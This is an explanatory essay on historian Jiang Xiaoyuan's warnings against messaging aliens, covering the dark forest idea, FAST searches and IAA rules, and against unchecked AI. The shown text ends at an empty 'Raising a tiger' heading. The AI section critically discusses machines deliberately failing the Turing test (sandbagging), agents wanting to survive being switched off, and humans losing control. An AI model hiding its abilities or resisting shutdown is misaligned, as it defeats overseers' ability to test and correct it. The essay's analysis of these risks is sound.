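# Jiang Xiaoyuan on contacting extraterrestrials and on artificial intelligence

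## Jiang Xiaoyuan, the search for extraterrestrials and the dark forest

Jiang Xiaoyuan (江晓原) is a historian of science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. In China he has warned against contact with alien civilizations and the unchecked development of artificial intelligence, both of which enthusiasts for science tend to welcome. Both warnings start from the idea that some mistakes leave nobody able to learn from them, so people have to weigh the danger before they act. It is harder to say whether the two warnings are a single argument. That depends on what astronomers do when they search for aliens, what the novelist Liu Cixin wrote about a hostile universe, and what Jiang said. Liu's ideas and Jiang's are easy to confuse, especially since the two men have published a conversation with each other.

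### A historian trained in astrophysics

Jiang was born in Shanghai in 1955 and studied astrophysics before turning to the history of science, in which he earned a doctorate at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in 1988. The Academy gave him an exceptional early promotion to professor in 1994. In 1999 he moved to Shanghai Jiao Tong University and founded China's first department of the history of science. These dates come from a biographical note to a lecture he gave on alien civilizations, which a forum user, 我思故我在! (2005), reposted as *星文明与时空旅行* ("Alien Civilizations and Travel Through Time and Space"). The note credits him with more than twenty books, including studies of astronomy in ancient China, a history of astrology, and a work that uses astronomical records to date King Wu's conquest of the Shang dynasty.

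He also criticizes scientism, the belief that science can solve every problem and that its progress is always good. He objects mostly to deference. One example is a lecture that the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Daily* printed as *江晓原：我们不能再跪拜影响因子了！* (roughly, "We can't go on kneeling to the impact factor!") (Jiang, 2017). The impact factor measures how often, on average, researchers cite a journal's recent articles. Jiang told his audience that a decade earlier the Chinese Academy of Sciences and some universities had paid 250,000 to 300,000 yuan for a paper in *Nature*. He said the journal owed its mythical standing in China partly to good marketing.

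Jiang came to this subject by a slightly odd route. He and his collaborator Mu Yunqiu had been studying the science fiction that *Nature* publishes when they came across an article by Eugene Garfield promoting the impact factor, and they decided to investigate it. Jiang regularly works on science fiction, which he reviews as a literature of ideas. In *善可有恶果，恶可有善因* ("Good Can Bear Evil Fruit, Evil Can Have Good Causes"), a review of a novel by Wang Jinkang in which God turns out to be an alien, Jiang (2012) explains why the lack of any sign of extraterrestrials is a puzzle.

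### Listening and sending

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) is the effort to detect technosignatures, meaning evidence of alien technology (Czech, MacMahon and colleagues, 2026, *Breakthrough Listen's Automated Commensal Technosignature Survey with MeerKAT*). Researchers have mostly listened for artificial radio signals. The physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison made the case for this in *Nature* in 1959. The astronomer Frank Drake tried it in 1960 with a 26-metre dish at Green Bank, West Virginia, and called the attempt Project Ozma. For a while he thought he had detected an alien signal, but it came from a secret military test.

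Public money for such work has been unreliable. NASA adopted two SETI programmes in the late 1970s, but the US Congress later ended the agency's SETI funding. Private donors took over. Paul Allen, a founder of Microsoft, helped pay for Project Phoenix, a survey of about a thousand nearby sunlike stars. In 2015 the investor Yuri Milner launched Breakthrough Listen with 100 million dollars for ten years. Nobody has yet confirmed an extraterrestrial signal.

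Most radio searches look for a tone in a very narrow band of frequencies, because transmitters often produce such tones and natural sources rarely do. The tone should also drift slowly in frequency, since the Earth turns and a transmitter on another planet would be moving too. Satellites, aircraft and the telescope's own electronics also produce narrow tones, so signals are easy to find and nearly all the work goes into ruling out human ones.

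In active messaging, or METI, people deliberately send signals to possible alien civilizations. The best-known example is the Arecibo message of 1974, which a radio telescope in Puerto Rico beamed at M13, a star cluster about 25,000 light-years away. The message has so far covered about 0.2 percent of the distance, and an answer would arrive about 50,000 years after it was sent. Later senders chose much closer targets. In October 2008 a team used a radar dish at Yevpatoria in Crimea to send a message to Gliese 581, a star about 20 light-years away. In October 2017 another team transmitted from Tromsø in Norway to Luyten's Star, which is about 12 light-years away, so an answer could arrive in the early 2040s.

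The plaques on the Pioneer probes and the records on the Voyagers are also messages, though weaker ones. Zhang Tongjie (2025), in *生命摇篮之地外文明搜寻(SETI)* ("The Cradle of Life: The Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations"), compares them to bottles drifting in the ocean. Zhang, an astronomer at Beijing Normal University, leads much of China's radio search. His slides also mention *A Beacon in the Galaxy*, a 2022 proposal for a new broadcast from scientists at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and a professor at his university. Chinese researchers have therefore helped plan messages as well as listen for them.

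Listening for signals reveals nothing about the listener and can stop at any time, but a radio message can't be recalled once it is sent. This distinction matters for everything Jiang says about contact, although it is a little less clear than it looks, because anyone who detected a signal would immediately have to decide whether to reply.

### Where is everybody?

Drake also left the field its best-known piece of arithmetic. At a meeting in 1961 he offered a way of estimating how many technological civilizations exist in the galaxy at any one time, which can take this form:

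N = S × a × b × c × d × L / T

S is the number of stars in the galaxy, *a* the fraction with planets, *b* the fraction of those planetary systems where life arises, *c* the fraction of cases where life becomes intelligent, and *d* the fraction where intelligent life develops technology. L is how long a technological civilization lasts on average and T is the age of the galaxy, so L/T is the fraction of the galaxy's history during which a typical one exists. Estimates at the time ran from 1,000 to 100,000 civilizations, while other people put the number between 1 and 1,000, where 1 would mean ours is the only one. Hardly anyone knew the values of the middle terms, and a small change in any of them changes the result a lot.

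If the number is large, though, it is puzzling that there is no sign of other civilizations, since the galaxy is old enough for some to have had an enormous head start. This is the Fermi paradox, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who is supposed to have asked "But where is everybody?" over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950. In his 2012 review, Jiang wrote that if aliens existed, they ought to have turned up by now. He then described one proposed explanation, the zoo hypothesis, which holds that advanced aliens know about the Earth and leave it alone so that its inhabitants can develop undisturbed. The dark forest is another explanation, and a much less comforting one.

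### The dark forest, step by step

Liu Cixin's trilogy opens in the late 1960s, during the Cultural Revolution, whose violence turns a young woman named Ye Wenjie against humanity. Years later she answers a signal from a nearby star system, which prompts an invasion fleet to set out for Earth. In the second volume, *The Dark Forest* (2008), Ye gives the sociologist Luo Ji the starting points for a science she calls cosmic sociology, and Luo later works out their implications.

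1. **Survival.** Survival is a civilization's first need.
2. **Expansion.** Civilizations keep growing, but the total matter in the universe stays the same. Sooner or later, then, they compete for it.
3. **The chain of suspicion.** Two civilizations that discover each other cannot tell whether the other is peaceful. Even if A is peaceful and believes that B is too, A doesn't know whether B believes this of A, or what B thinks A believes about B, and so on without end. On Earth people can break such a chain by talking, and they share a biology and often a culture. Across light-years, a single exchange may take decades and the parties may have nothing in common.
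4. **The technological explosion.** Technology can advance in sudden leaps. A civilization that looks primitive when its neighbour first detects it may have overtaken that neighbour by the time a message or a fleet arrives. Weakness today is therefore no guarantee of safety tomorrow.
5. **The conclusion.** Talking is dangerous because it reveals where you are, and ignoring the other side leaves it time to grow. The safest course is to destroy any civilization you find, before it can do the same to you, and otherwise to keep quiet.

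This reasoning gives the title its image, which Andersen sums up in *China could make first contact with aliens* as a moonless woodland where every civilization is a hidden hunter. It also answers the Fermi paradox by proposing that the galaxy may be full of life, but we detect none because the civilizations that revealed themselves are dead and the rest have learned to hide.

The two axioms don't imply the conclusion on their own. Step 3 leads to uncertainty about a neighbour's intentions, which by itself is a reason for caution. It becomes a reason for attack only if a strike takes few resources, will very probably succeed, and won't show anybody else where it came from. All three conditions hold in Liu's novels, where attackers have weapons that can wipe out a solar system with little effort. If a strike might fail, or might expose the attacker to a third party, hiding looks better than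 attacking.

However, the argument requires only a few civilizations that reason this way and have the means to act on it. The others would then have good grounds for silence, including those that would never attack anyone. This weaker version is more interesting for anyone considering real transmissions, because it depends only on the possibility that such civilizations exist and doesn't assume that all of them are hostile.

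The dark forest is a plot device that gives humanity, hopelessly outmatched by the invaders, something to bargain with. Luo Ji can threaten to broadcast the position of the invaders' home world to the whole forest. According to Andersen, Liu is reluctant to draw connections between his books and the real world, though he grants that he was influenced by the history of encounters between technologically advanced civilizations and the original inhabitants of a place. Outside his fiction, Liu has warned that contact could come at any time and might mean extinction. A reader can share that concern without accepting the novel's cosmic sociology.

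The idea had forerunners. In the 1960s Fred Saberhagen wrote stories about the Berserkers, self-reproducing machines that hunt down living things. The astronomer and novelist David Brin included "deadly probes" in a 1983 survey of explanations for the great silence, and Greg Bear's novel *The Forge of God* (1987) likened humanity to an infant crying in a wood full of wolves. Liu dropped the machines and derived the danger from the situation itself. His version is harder to check, because roaming machines should leave traces that astronomers could find, while civilizations in hiding would leave as few as possible.

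### China's search

The world's largest single-dish radio telescope, the Five-hundred-meter Aperture Spherical Telescope (FAST), opened in China's Guizhou province in September 2016. SETI is one of its five key science objectives, as Song, Tao and colleagues (2025) note in *A Deep SETI Search for Technosignatures in the TRAPPIST-1 System with FAST*. Engineers installed a dedicated signal processor for SETI in 2018, test surveys followed in 2019, and the search officially began on 28 April 2020. When the news spread online, someone commented "Do not answer!" three times, the warning a sympathetic alien sends in Liu's first volume.

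Zhang Zhouxiang (2020), in the *China Daily* column *Hold FAST, aliens aren't invading*, responded that any aliens were too far away to arrive soon. He did not mention that the FAST search only receives signals. Still, the commenter was right about the plot of the novel, in which the fatal act is the reply, and only someone who has been listening can reply.

The programme is small. Zhang Tongjie counts 116.9 hours of FAST time that his group won for targeted SETI in five rounds of applications between 2020 and 2025. The group received 16 hours in the 2024 round, and astronomers requested nearly 10,000 hours in total that year. One reviewer conceded that the project might count as a "fishing expedition" but thought it was worth trying.

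*A Wavelet-Integrated Search Pipeline for Narrowband Technosignatures in FAST Observations* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a search through 2021 recordings of 33 planetary systems. FAST's receiver has 19 beams, which look at slightly different patches of sky at once. A signal from a target star should appear only in the central beam, so anything that appears in several beams is almost certainly of human origin. The software started with 139,127 detections, grouped them into 6,402 events and kept 803 candidates after comparing the beams. Inspection by eye cut these to two, one of which earlier work had traced to interference. The other came from the direction of K2-155, a star about 240 light-years away. It passed the beam test, and its frequency drifted at a believable rate. But it appeared in only one of the receiver's two polarizations, and similar tones turned up near the same frequency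 when the telescope pointed at three other stars that day. The team considers interference the likelier source and keeps the signal as a low-priority candidate.

FAST has since been used to search for signals from a nearer object, 3I/ATLAS, the third known interstellar visitor to the solar system and by all appearances a comet. Li, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *Narrowband Radio Technosignature Search toward 3I/ATLAS with FAST*, observed it for an hour on each of four dates between October 2025 and January 2026 and found no credible signal. The search was sensitive to a transmitter of about three thousandths of a watt, but it covered only narrow tones between 1.05 and 1.45 gigahertz during those four hours.

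The next step would be the Square Kilometre Array (SKA), an international radio observatory under construction in South Africa and Australia. At a Chinese SKA conference in Shanghai in May 2025, Zhang Tongjie and two colleagues presented plans to use it for SETI. An array of widely separated antennas can identify interference better than a single dish, because interference near one antenna does not match what the distant ones record. It can also locate a signal more precisely. Zhang's slides from that August sketch a possible Chinese programme for 2026 to 2036, with a budget comparable to Breakthrough Listen's, a new 100-metre telescope and a dedicated array stretching into the western deserts. This is a research group's wish list, and Zhang ends it by appealing to companies such as Tencent and Alibaba for money. FAST is also due to expand. At its tenth anniversary in September 2026, its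 team said it would press on with the second phase of the project, according to Global Times' *China's FAST telescope to advance with Phase II construction* (2026). Zhang also gives his own group the task of working with space lawyers on the law and ethics of SETI.

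## Jiang's case against contacting extraterrestrials

In the published excerpts from a 2005 lecture at East China Normal University in Shanghai, Jiang described projects searching for extraterrestrials with sympathy and did not sound like an opponent of contact. For one project, volunteers downloaded 256 kilobytes of data at a time, about 100 seconds of observations from the Arecibo telescope, and their home computers processed it while idle. In the excerpts, Jiang gave no warning about the searches and did not mention sending messages.

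Jiang complained that few Chinese astronomers would discuss extraterrestrials. When they had to comment, he said, they insisted that every UFO sighting was a mistake or a fake and denied that advanced aliens could exist. He thought their fear of the subject had no rational basis and perhaps came from the old habit of dismissing talk of aliens as "pseudoscience". He also criticized the use of Drake's formula to prove that we are alone. He argued that even if each galaxy held just one civilization, an infinite universe would hold infinitely many, and that the formula counts only life of the kind found on Earth.

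Some scientists argued that UFOs couldn't be alien ships because visitors so advanced would have no reason to hide. Jiang replied that this was human reasoning. The visitors might think it dangerous to deal carelessly with an unfamiliar civilization, even a primitive one, or they might find us no more worth talking to than we find ants. Liu Cixin published *The Dark Forest* three years later, so it wasn't Jiang's source for the idea that a strong civilization might have cause to fear a weak one. But Jiang was only listing possibilities and did not use them to advise people on Earth.

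Little is recorded about how he got from there to opposing contact. The best clue is a paper he wrote with Mu Yunqiu, *霍金的意义：上帝、外星人和世界的真实性* ("The Significance of Hawking: God, Aliens and the Reality of the World"). *Beijing Evening News* (2026) used it as one of two main sources for an article titled *别跟外星人打招呼？* ("Don't Say Hello to Aliens?"). In 2010 the physicist Stephen Hawking told television viewers that contact would be unwise, because aliens might come looking for resources and treat us as Europeans treated the peoples of the New World. *Alien horror*, a sceptical blog post from Scientific American, placed Hawking in a growing chorus of "cautious naysayers—or nervous nellies". In the same year Hawking and Leonard Mlodinow published *The Grand Design*, which argued that physics can explain the origin of the universe without God and that our picture of reality depends on the model we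 use. The title of Jiang and Mu's paper covers all three subjects, so they probably wrote it in late 2010 or soon after.

That gives a rough date for Jiang's interest in Hawking's warning, but it doesn't give his reasons or prove that he had changed his mind. He may not have needed to, because in 2005 he was defending the right to take aliens seriously, and someone who does so has more cause to worry about them.

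### The argument

The case against sending messages to extraterrestrials can be made in five steps, reconstructed here from the 2005 lecture and the wider debate. Only the points attributed to Jiang by name come from him.

1. Any civilization able to answer a message is probably far more advanced than ours.
2. Nobody on Earth can know its intentions in advance.
3. If it turned out to be hostile, the harm might be impossible to undo.
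4. A few people with a transmitter would be taking that risk for everyone else.
5. So they should not send.

None of the first four steps depends on the dark forest. Step 2 resembles Liu's chain of suspicion, but it requires only ordinary ignorance. The dark forest would add a motive by explaining why a civilization with no grudge and no desire for the Earth might still attack. Someone who rejects Liu's cosmic sociology can still accept all five steps, but the danger will seem less likely without that explanation.

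### Strength and distance

People usually support step 1 with an argument from age, which the science writer Steven Johnson set out in the *New York Times Magazine* in July 2017. The universe is almost 14 billion years old and people have used radio for about a century, so we are unlikely to reach anyone who started using it after we did. *Wrestling with METI* (2017), a post on the interstellar travel website Centauri Dreams, calls this assumption sensible enough.

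Step 1 depends on how long civilizations use radio. If they use it for L years on average, and we come across one at a random point in that span, the chance that it has had radio for less time than our roughly 100 years is about 100/L. That is one in a hundred if L is 10,000 years and one in two if L is 200, but with so short a span there would be very few civilizations to write to. Step 1 is therefore fairly secure whenever a message has much chance of being answered.

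Jiang's lecture gives an idea of how large the gap could be. He used a scale from the Soviet astrophysicist Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilizations by the power they could put into communication. A Type I civilization commands 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ watts, roughly the power budget of a planet. Type II has the output of a star, about 10²⁶ watts, and Type III that of a galaxy, about 10³⁶. Jiang put the Earth at 0.7. He asked whether a Type III civilization would take any interest in us, and the comparison with ants suggested that it would not. Such a civilization could still harm us, just as people with no interest in ants destroy their nests when they pour concrete.

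Jiang did not think distance ruled out a threat from an older civilization. He said that a ship would have to reach about a tenth of the speed of light before a trip to the nearest stars made practical sense, and that none of the proposed designs, which included rockets driven by nuclear explosions and by antimatter, could yet be built. But even if humans can't make the trip, he said, a civilization with better technology could come here.

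An attacker might not have to send a crew. A one-tonne projectile travelling at a tenth of the speed of light carries about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ joules, the energy of roughly 100 million tons of TNT. A Type I civilization with 10¹⁶ watts of power produces that much in 45 seconds, so energy would not be the obstacle, even though losses in the launcher would increase the amount needed. Aiming accurately enough to hit a planet from light-years away would be very difficult, however.

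Distance does guarantee a delay. The 2017 message to Luyten's Star should arrive around 2030, and a projectile launched on receipt at a tenth of the speed of light would reach Earth around 2150. The delay would leave a century or more to prepare, but it also means that the senders would never face the consequences, which makes step 4 harder to dismiss.

### Intentions

The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that intelligent species may be benign and share what they know with anyone willing to listen, or that intelligence may consume whatever it meets. Centauri Dreams (2007) cites him with approval and adds that nobody knows which possibility, if either, prevails.

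People who claim to know more tend to argue from human behaviour. In *Looking for encounters of the space kind*, Quan and Yu (2016) quote Hawking's view that "the outcome would be much as when Columbus landed in America". They also quote the Chinese science fiction writer Han Song, who thinks aliens may want to connect with others as humans do, and cites the internet as proof of this human desire. Jiang's remark about human reasoning applies to both Hawking and Han, because each projected one side of human history onto beings with whom we may share nothing.

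It also applies to Wu Ji, a space scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who told CCTV News (2026), in *《三体》经典警告成真？国际太空科学界发声* ("Has the Classic Warning in *The Three-Body Problem* Come True?"), that human civilization has outgrown the dark forest stage. Even if humans have outgrown it, that is weak evidence about other civilizations. Wu also said that contact is technically very hard and might require something like coded gamma rays. That is a better reason for calm, but it is equally a reason to doubt that sending messages will work.

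In *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (2011), Seth Baum, Jacob Haqq-Misra and Shawn Domagal-Goldman sorted contact scenarios into beneficial, neutral and harmful ones. Aliens might help us solve our problems, ignore us, or be merely a nuisance. The harmful scenarios don't all involve malice. Visitors could bring a disease or cause an accident, and a message could itself do damage. Aliens with strong ethical principles might attack because they judged humanity a danger to its surroundings. A civilization could therefore be good by its own standards and still be a threat, so arguing that aliens are probably moral would not answer step 2.

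A list of scenarios gives no probabilities, so the case against sending relies on an asymmetry between two possible mistakes. *地外文明准则更新 “不要回答”仍是铁律* ("Rules on Alien Civilizations Updated: 'Do Not Answer' Still an Iron Law"; *Beijing Daily*, 2026) compares them to misjudging a person. Mistaking a good person for a bad one loses you a friend, but the opposite mistake may get you killed. This is a precautionary argument, and a general problem with such arguments is that almost any act could conceivably lead to catastrophe. A more specific objection is that friendly aliens might know how to prevent a disaster that would otherwise destroy us, so staying silent could also lead to deaths. The reply is that silence, unlike sending, leaves the choice open, since people who wait can still send later if they learn something reassuring. This holds as long as the aliens' help would still be useful when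 it comes.

The *Beijing Daily* article also gives grounds for optimism. Space is so empty that civilizations can hardly threaten one another quickly, and interstellar war would be ruinously expensive for an uncertain gain. Over a long series of exchanges, two sides could come to trust each other, as players in a repeated game often do. But cooperation in such games depends on each player being able to punish a betrayal in a later round, which is impossible if the first strike destroys the other side. Each round would also take decades. The expense of war is a stronger argument for optimism, because it challenges Liu's assumption that attackers can strike cheaply and be certain of success.

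### Whether Earth can still hide

A more awkward objection from advocates of messaging is that it may be too late for silence. METI International (2017), an organisation that promotes messaging, announced a conference session on the question. Radio has leaked from the Earth for almost a century, so anyone living on one of the thousands of planets within 100 light-years might already know about us.

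But a signal that has passed a planet may still be too weak for anyone there to detect. Its strength at distance *d* is

F = P × G / 4πd²

where P is the transmitter's power and G, the gain, is how much more intense the beam is than it would be if the same power spread out in every direction. The distance at which a given receiver can pick it up therefore grows with the square root of P × G. Ordinary radio and television spread widely and fade into the noise beyond about one light-year, and the nearest star is more than four light-years off. A narrow beam with a gain of a million would, with the same power and the same receiver, carry a thousand times farther. The deliberate messages of recent decades were for a short time many orders of magnitude brighter than the leakage.

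Detection also depends on the receiver. One that is a thousand times wider detects the same signal a thousand times farther away, and according to step 1, the aliens are far ahead of us. The more advanced they are, the more likely they are to have noticed us already, and the less a message adds. Jiang made a similar point in his lecture. Dyson had proposed that an advanced civilization would enclose its star in an immense structure to capture the energy, perhaps by taking apart a planet like Jupiter for materials. Jiang said that an alien traveller who saw the Sun still shining would know at once that the solar system's inhabitants were at an early stage. Such a traveller would not need a message to find us or to see how weak we are.

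The danger of sending messages into space comes from civilizations that could harm us but have not yet noticed us. Nobody knows how many such civilizations exist, if any. Silence gives imperfect protection because our television broadcasts have already leaked into space. It would be pointless only if every dangerous civilization had receivers good enough to pick up those old broadcasts.

The messages sent so far may not have changed much either. The physicist James Benford examined whether recent transmissions could be heard at their destinations, and Cooper (2017), in *METI*, considered the implications if this is unlikely. There would then be time to seek agreement before anyone builds a transmitter strong enough to be heard. This helps the opponents of sending more than the senders, because the senders' best defence of past messages would be that nobody will receive them.

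### Listening

Nothing in Jiang's 2005 lecture suggests that he objected to listening for extraterrestrial signals, and there is no clear evidence that he did later. Listening does not reveal our presence, but two groups have argued, for opposite purposes, that listening and sending are hard to separate.

Supporters of sending messages say that listeners have no right to complain. In 2007 Alexander Zaitsev, a Russian radio scientist whose institute had used the dish at Yevpatoria for several messages, told the International Astronautical Congress in Hyderabad that searching and messaging depend on each other (Centauri Dreams, 2007). If every civilization listened and none transmitted, all the searches would fail. This is a fair point about what listeners hope for, but it does not oblige anyone to transmit. Older and stronger civilizations are best placed to take the risk, and a newcomer can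 reasonably let them go first.

Douglas Vakoch, the president of METI International, goes further and says that everyone who takes part in SETI is already endorsing transmissions. Mounk, who invited him to a debate after publishing an essay against messaging extraterrestrials, calls him the most prominent advocate of the practice in *Douglas Vakoch on The Promise and Perils of Contacting Extraterrestrials*. NASA Watch's *We just sent a message to try to talk to aliens* reprints Vakoch's remark that once a search succeeded, there would be "no way to prevent a cacophony of responses from Earth". He means this as a defence of sending, but a cautious reader could conclude that if a detection would set off uncontrolled replies, and such replies are dangerous, then listening is dangerous too. This is the best ground on which someone with Jiang's reputation might object to a telescope that only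 receives, though its strength depends on whether anybody could stop the replies.

The other worry about listening is that a state might believe a rival had a private channel to a far more advanced civilization, and might act on that belief whether or not the channel was useful. John Traphagan and Ken Wisian, a retired US Air Force general, raised this concern in their work on SETI and power politics, which Wisian (2020) summarises in *On SETI, International Law, and Realpolitik*. Open data would remove much of the danger, because if one large telescope can detect a signal, others usually can too. The concern is therefore hardly a reason to stop listening.

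### Who may send and who may reply

Step 4 is the least speculative part of the argument because it would hold even if aliens did not exist. A small team can choose a star, book a transmitter and speak for everyone on Earth without giving anyone else a say. People also disagree about aliens. *Beijing Evening News* cites an American survey of 2,000 people in which 67 percent said they were curious about aliens and 31 percent said they were afraid.

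Opposition to messaging extraterrestrials is common among those who search for their signals. Dan Werthimer, who searches for signals at the University of California, Berkeley, told *New Scientist* that 98 percent of astronomers and SETI researchers think messaging is potentially dangerous, though he was probably giving an impression rather than a poll result. After Johnson's article appeared in 2017, Centauri Dreams' *METI* (2017) printed a joint reply from a group of critics who had been prominent in these debates for years.

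Many of the critics are not calling for permanent silence. Michael Michaud, a former American diplomat, had resigned by the end of 2007 from the SETI study group of the International Academy of Astronautics (IAA), partly over the practice of beaming signals at will. Yet he told Nautilus that "our purpose is not to prevent communication". He wanted an international discussion, which a body such as the UN Security Council might lead, and then a rational decision before anyone sent signals. But if Liu's dark forest reasoning were correct, sending would be a mistake even if all of humanity voted for it. Step 4 supports the view that no one should send signals without agreement, but the view that no one should ever send them requires confidence that the risk is too high whoever approves it. It is not clear which view Jiang holds.

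The existing rules are much closer to Michaud's position. The IAA, a non-governmental body, first issued a declaration of principles on how to handle a detection in 1989, revised it in 2010 and published a new version in June 2026. As *Beijing Daily* summarises its eight principles, researchers should:

- check a suspicious signal with other observers before making claims about it;
- report a confirmed one openly to scientists, the public and the United Nations;
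- keep copies of the data in widely separated places;
- ask the International Telecommunication Union to protect the frequency from human transmissions.

Nobody should send a response before international consultation through authoritative bodies, including the United Nations. The consultation would also decide what the response says.

This rule immediately reminded Chinese readers of "Do not answer!", but it has been in the declaration since 1989. CCTV News reports that the new version makes replying harder, requiring full consultation and consensus at the United Nations, and tightens the checks on signals. The report links these changes to more sensitive telescopes and the growing possibility that someone will use artificial intelligence to fake a signal. If the standard really is consensus, any one government could block a reply, so the rule would in practice be fairly close to a ban on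 replying.

The declaration has two large gaps. First, it is not law, and the academy cannot punish anyone who ignores it. Chinese internet users pointed to this real weakness when they joked about which UN department they should call and whether it had a phone number. Second, and more important for active messaging, the rule on responses applies only after somebody has detected a signal. A team that sends a greeting to a silent star isn't responding to anyone, so the rule didn't cover the messages to Gliese 581 and Luyten's Star, and it wouldn't cover a similar message now.

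## Jiang's case against developing artificial intelligence

Jiang made his case against artificial intelligence (AI) in two *Wenhui Daily* articles, and other people disagreed with him in both. In April 2015 the reporter Liu Liyuan (2015) quoted him at length in a feature, which the journal *Science and Technology Review* reprinted as *智能机器人会超越人类吗* ("Will Intelligent Robots Surpass Humans?"). On 8 July 2017 he spoke at a forum that the newspaper held before about 300 people and published as *人工智能：边原创冲刺边伦理"刹车"* (roughly, "AI: Sprinting for Originality with a Foot on the Ethical Brake"). The other speakers were Wei Hui, a computer scientist at Fudan University, and Lin Longnian, a brain researcher at East China Normal University. The Fudan sociologist Yu Hai chaired the forum.

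Years before ChatGPT, Jiang was already telling Liu that AI and bioengineering were the two most dangerous things humans were doing. The most impressive machines anyone mentioned then were IBM's quiz champion Watson and AlphaGo, which had just beaten the Go champion Ke Jie 3–0.

### Can a creation surpass its maker?

Many people who thought AI could never overtake humans argued that machines imitate people and an imitation can't exceed the original. Jiang replied that no theorem proves this and that children often turn out cleverer than their parents. He granted that machines were still far from overtaking humans, but he rejected the word "never" because nobody can predict a technical breakthrough and one might come soon.

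The comparison with parents and children refutes a supposed proof that machines can't surpass us, but it doesn't show that they're likely to. It is also loose, because parents don't design their children's brains. Chess programs would have been a better example, since they had been beating the people who wrote them for decades.

Liu also interviewed two sceptics. Li Jie, who directed a centre for intelligent maintenance at the University of Cincinnati, said that software learns only within its program and never thinks for itself. Chen Zifu, a doctoral student at Jiang's own university, called the brain a complex, open system that constantly exchanges information with the outside world, and said that computers were nowhere near simulating all of it. Liu added that the brain has about 100 billion neurons, while scientists could not yet explain a worm with 302. Chen's point is a good reason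 to doubt that anyone will soon copy a brain, but a machine might match people without copying the brain. Liu also observed that if nobody knows how consciousness arises in people, it is hard to say whether it could arise in a machine.

Jiang approached Li's boundary through a board-game program on his computer. The program kept improving by learning from strong players' games on the internet, until he won less than 20 percent of the time. Then he found a Ming dynasty line of play that was missing from the online databases, and his win rate rose to 70 percent. A programmer could fix this weakness by adding a rule, such as "after losing repeatedly, learn from your opponent". Jiang wondered whether a program might produce such a rule without being told to. He said that would be frightening, though he admitted that evidence was hard to find. AlphaGo, which trained partly on games against itself,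 came close to what he described, but its designers had chosen that method.

He also thought AI could advance quickly. Forecasters expected the step from weak AI, which handles particular tasks, to strong AI, which matches humans generally, to take decades. Their estimates for the step from strong AI to AI far more capable than humans ranged from two to thirty years. Jiang expected people to start losing control at the strong stage, and thought it might be too late by the time the signs were obvious.

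Jiang thought the internet made this worse. Isaac Asimov had imagined that robot intelligence would be limited because a single body can hold only so much computing hardware. A networked machine has no such limit, and it doesn't need a body because it could order parts and have them assembled.

Jiang took several of these pictures from films and television, and Xu Yingjin, a philosopher at Fudan, objects to that habit in general. In *阐释的偏差* ("Biased Interpretation"), Xu argues that science fiction films misrepresent how AI works and cause needless panic and needless hope. Jiang himself gave this objection some support when he told Liu that Western science fiction had an unwritten understanding with frontier research that the fiction should question the research and imagine bad outcomes. If so, the ten or so gloomy AI stories in the anthology from *Nature* that he and Mu Yunqiu had translated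 reflect a literary convention and are weak evidence about machines. His point about the missing theorem, however, doesn't depend on any story.

### Failing on purpose

In 1950 the British computer pioneer Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by conversation. In the usual version of the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell which is which.

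Jiang told Liu that machines planning to rebel would surely agree among themselves never to pass it, to avoid alarming anyone. He said much the same in 2017, just after Wei suggested that AI research should stop short of human consciousness. There the remark works as an objection to Wei's suggestion, because a limit is useful only if people can tell when a machine has reached it.

The logic of the remark is sound, even if it sounds like a joke. A machine that passes a test has the ability in question, but one that fails may either lack the ability or have had a reason to fail. Researchers now call such deliberate underperformance sandbagging and treat it as a practical problem when they test AI systems. The remark is not evidence that machines are hiding anything, though, because a weak machine and a strong one hiding its ability would get the same marks. Jiang's pact would also require machines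 to recognise a test, foresee how people will react to the result and rely on one another to keep the secret. Machines that capable would probably reveal their abilities elsewhere.

Jiang didn't explain why machines would rebel. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, offered a motive at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* (Jin and Qian, 2025) reports him saying that AI agents will want to survive and to achieve the goals people give them. A machine could want to survive without malice or resentment, because it can't finish its task if somebody switches it off.

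Dana Mackenzie (2023), in *生成式人工智能的惊人进展引发惊讶和担忧* ("Surprising Advances in Generative Artificial Intelligence Prompt Amazement—and Worries"), writes that many users thought ChatGPT had not only passed the Turing test but made it obsolete. This happened publicly and alarmed many people, but development continued. Jiang had assumed that a clear sign would put humanity on its guard. Because people can see such a sign and still not stop, the danger he described may be greater than he thought.

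### From lost jobs to lost control

At the forum, Jiang began with a more ordinary danger, unemployment. He said that AI experts respond to this worry by saying that new technology destroys old jobs but creates new ones. Yet the same experts say that AI will eventually be able to do more than 90 percent of jobs, and Jiang asked whether that figure included the new ones. He believed that mass unemployment would inevitably and irreversibly destabilize society, and that this might end with AI destroying humanity.

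His question about the 90 percent is fair. Even if the figure covers only existing jobs, as the experts could answer, a machine able to do 90 percent of those could probably do most new ones too.

The next step in Jiang's argument is weaker. A personnel manager in the audience described a solar-panel workshop in Hangzhou that had gone from more than 300 workers to 80. In his answer, which *Wenhui Daily* (2017) printed with Wei's lecture, Jiang asked whether existing institutions and morals could support a society in which most people didn't work. He said some imagine that idle people will live comfortably or do creative things, but that they would also have unlimited time to accumulate discontent. This could plausibly lead to unrest, but societies have recovered from unrest before, so it would be irreversible only if the jobs never returned and nobody found another way to share out income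 and status. Wei noted that many factories run short of workers each Spring Festival, when migrants go home, and that factories in Zhejiang badly wanted the machines.

Jiang did not explain how unrest would lead to extinction, the last step in his argument. Someone can take the economic danger seriously without accepting that step. Two weeks before the forum, the investor Kai-Fu Lee had written in the *New York Times* that the greatest threats from AI were to the balance of the world economy and of global power, as *Science and Technology Review* (2017) reported in *人工智能是否会威胁人类，现两极观点* ("Polarised Views on Whether AI Will Threaten Humanity").

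Jiang had a broad idea of what destroying humanity could mean. When an aerospace employee asked whether people and machines might evolve together, he replied that our sense of who we are rests on memory. If a machine could implant memories, he said, people might no longer know who they were, and merging with machines could be just a gentle way of being eliminated.

Jiang's practical advice about jobs was more modest. He said local governments could support industrial robots that brought better production technology, but should not encourage robots whose only benefit was lower costs.

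### Raising a tiger

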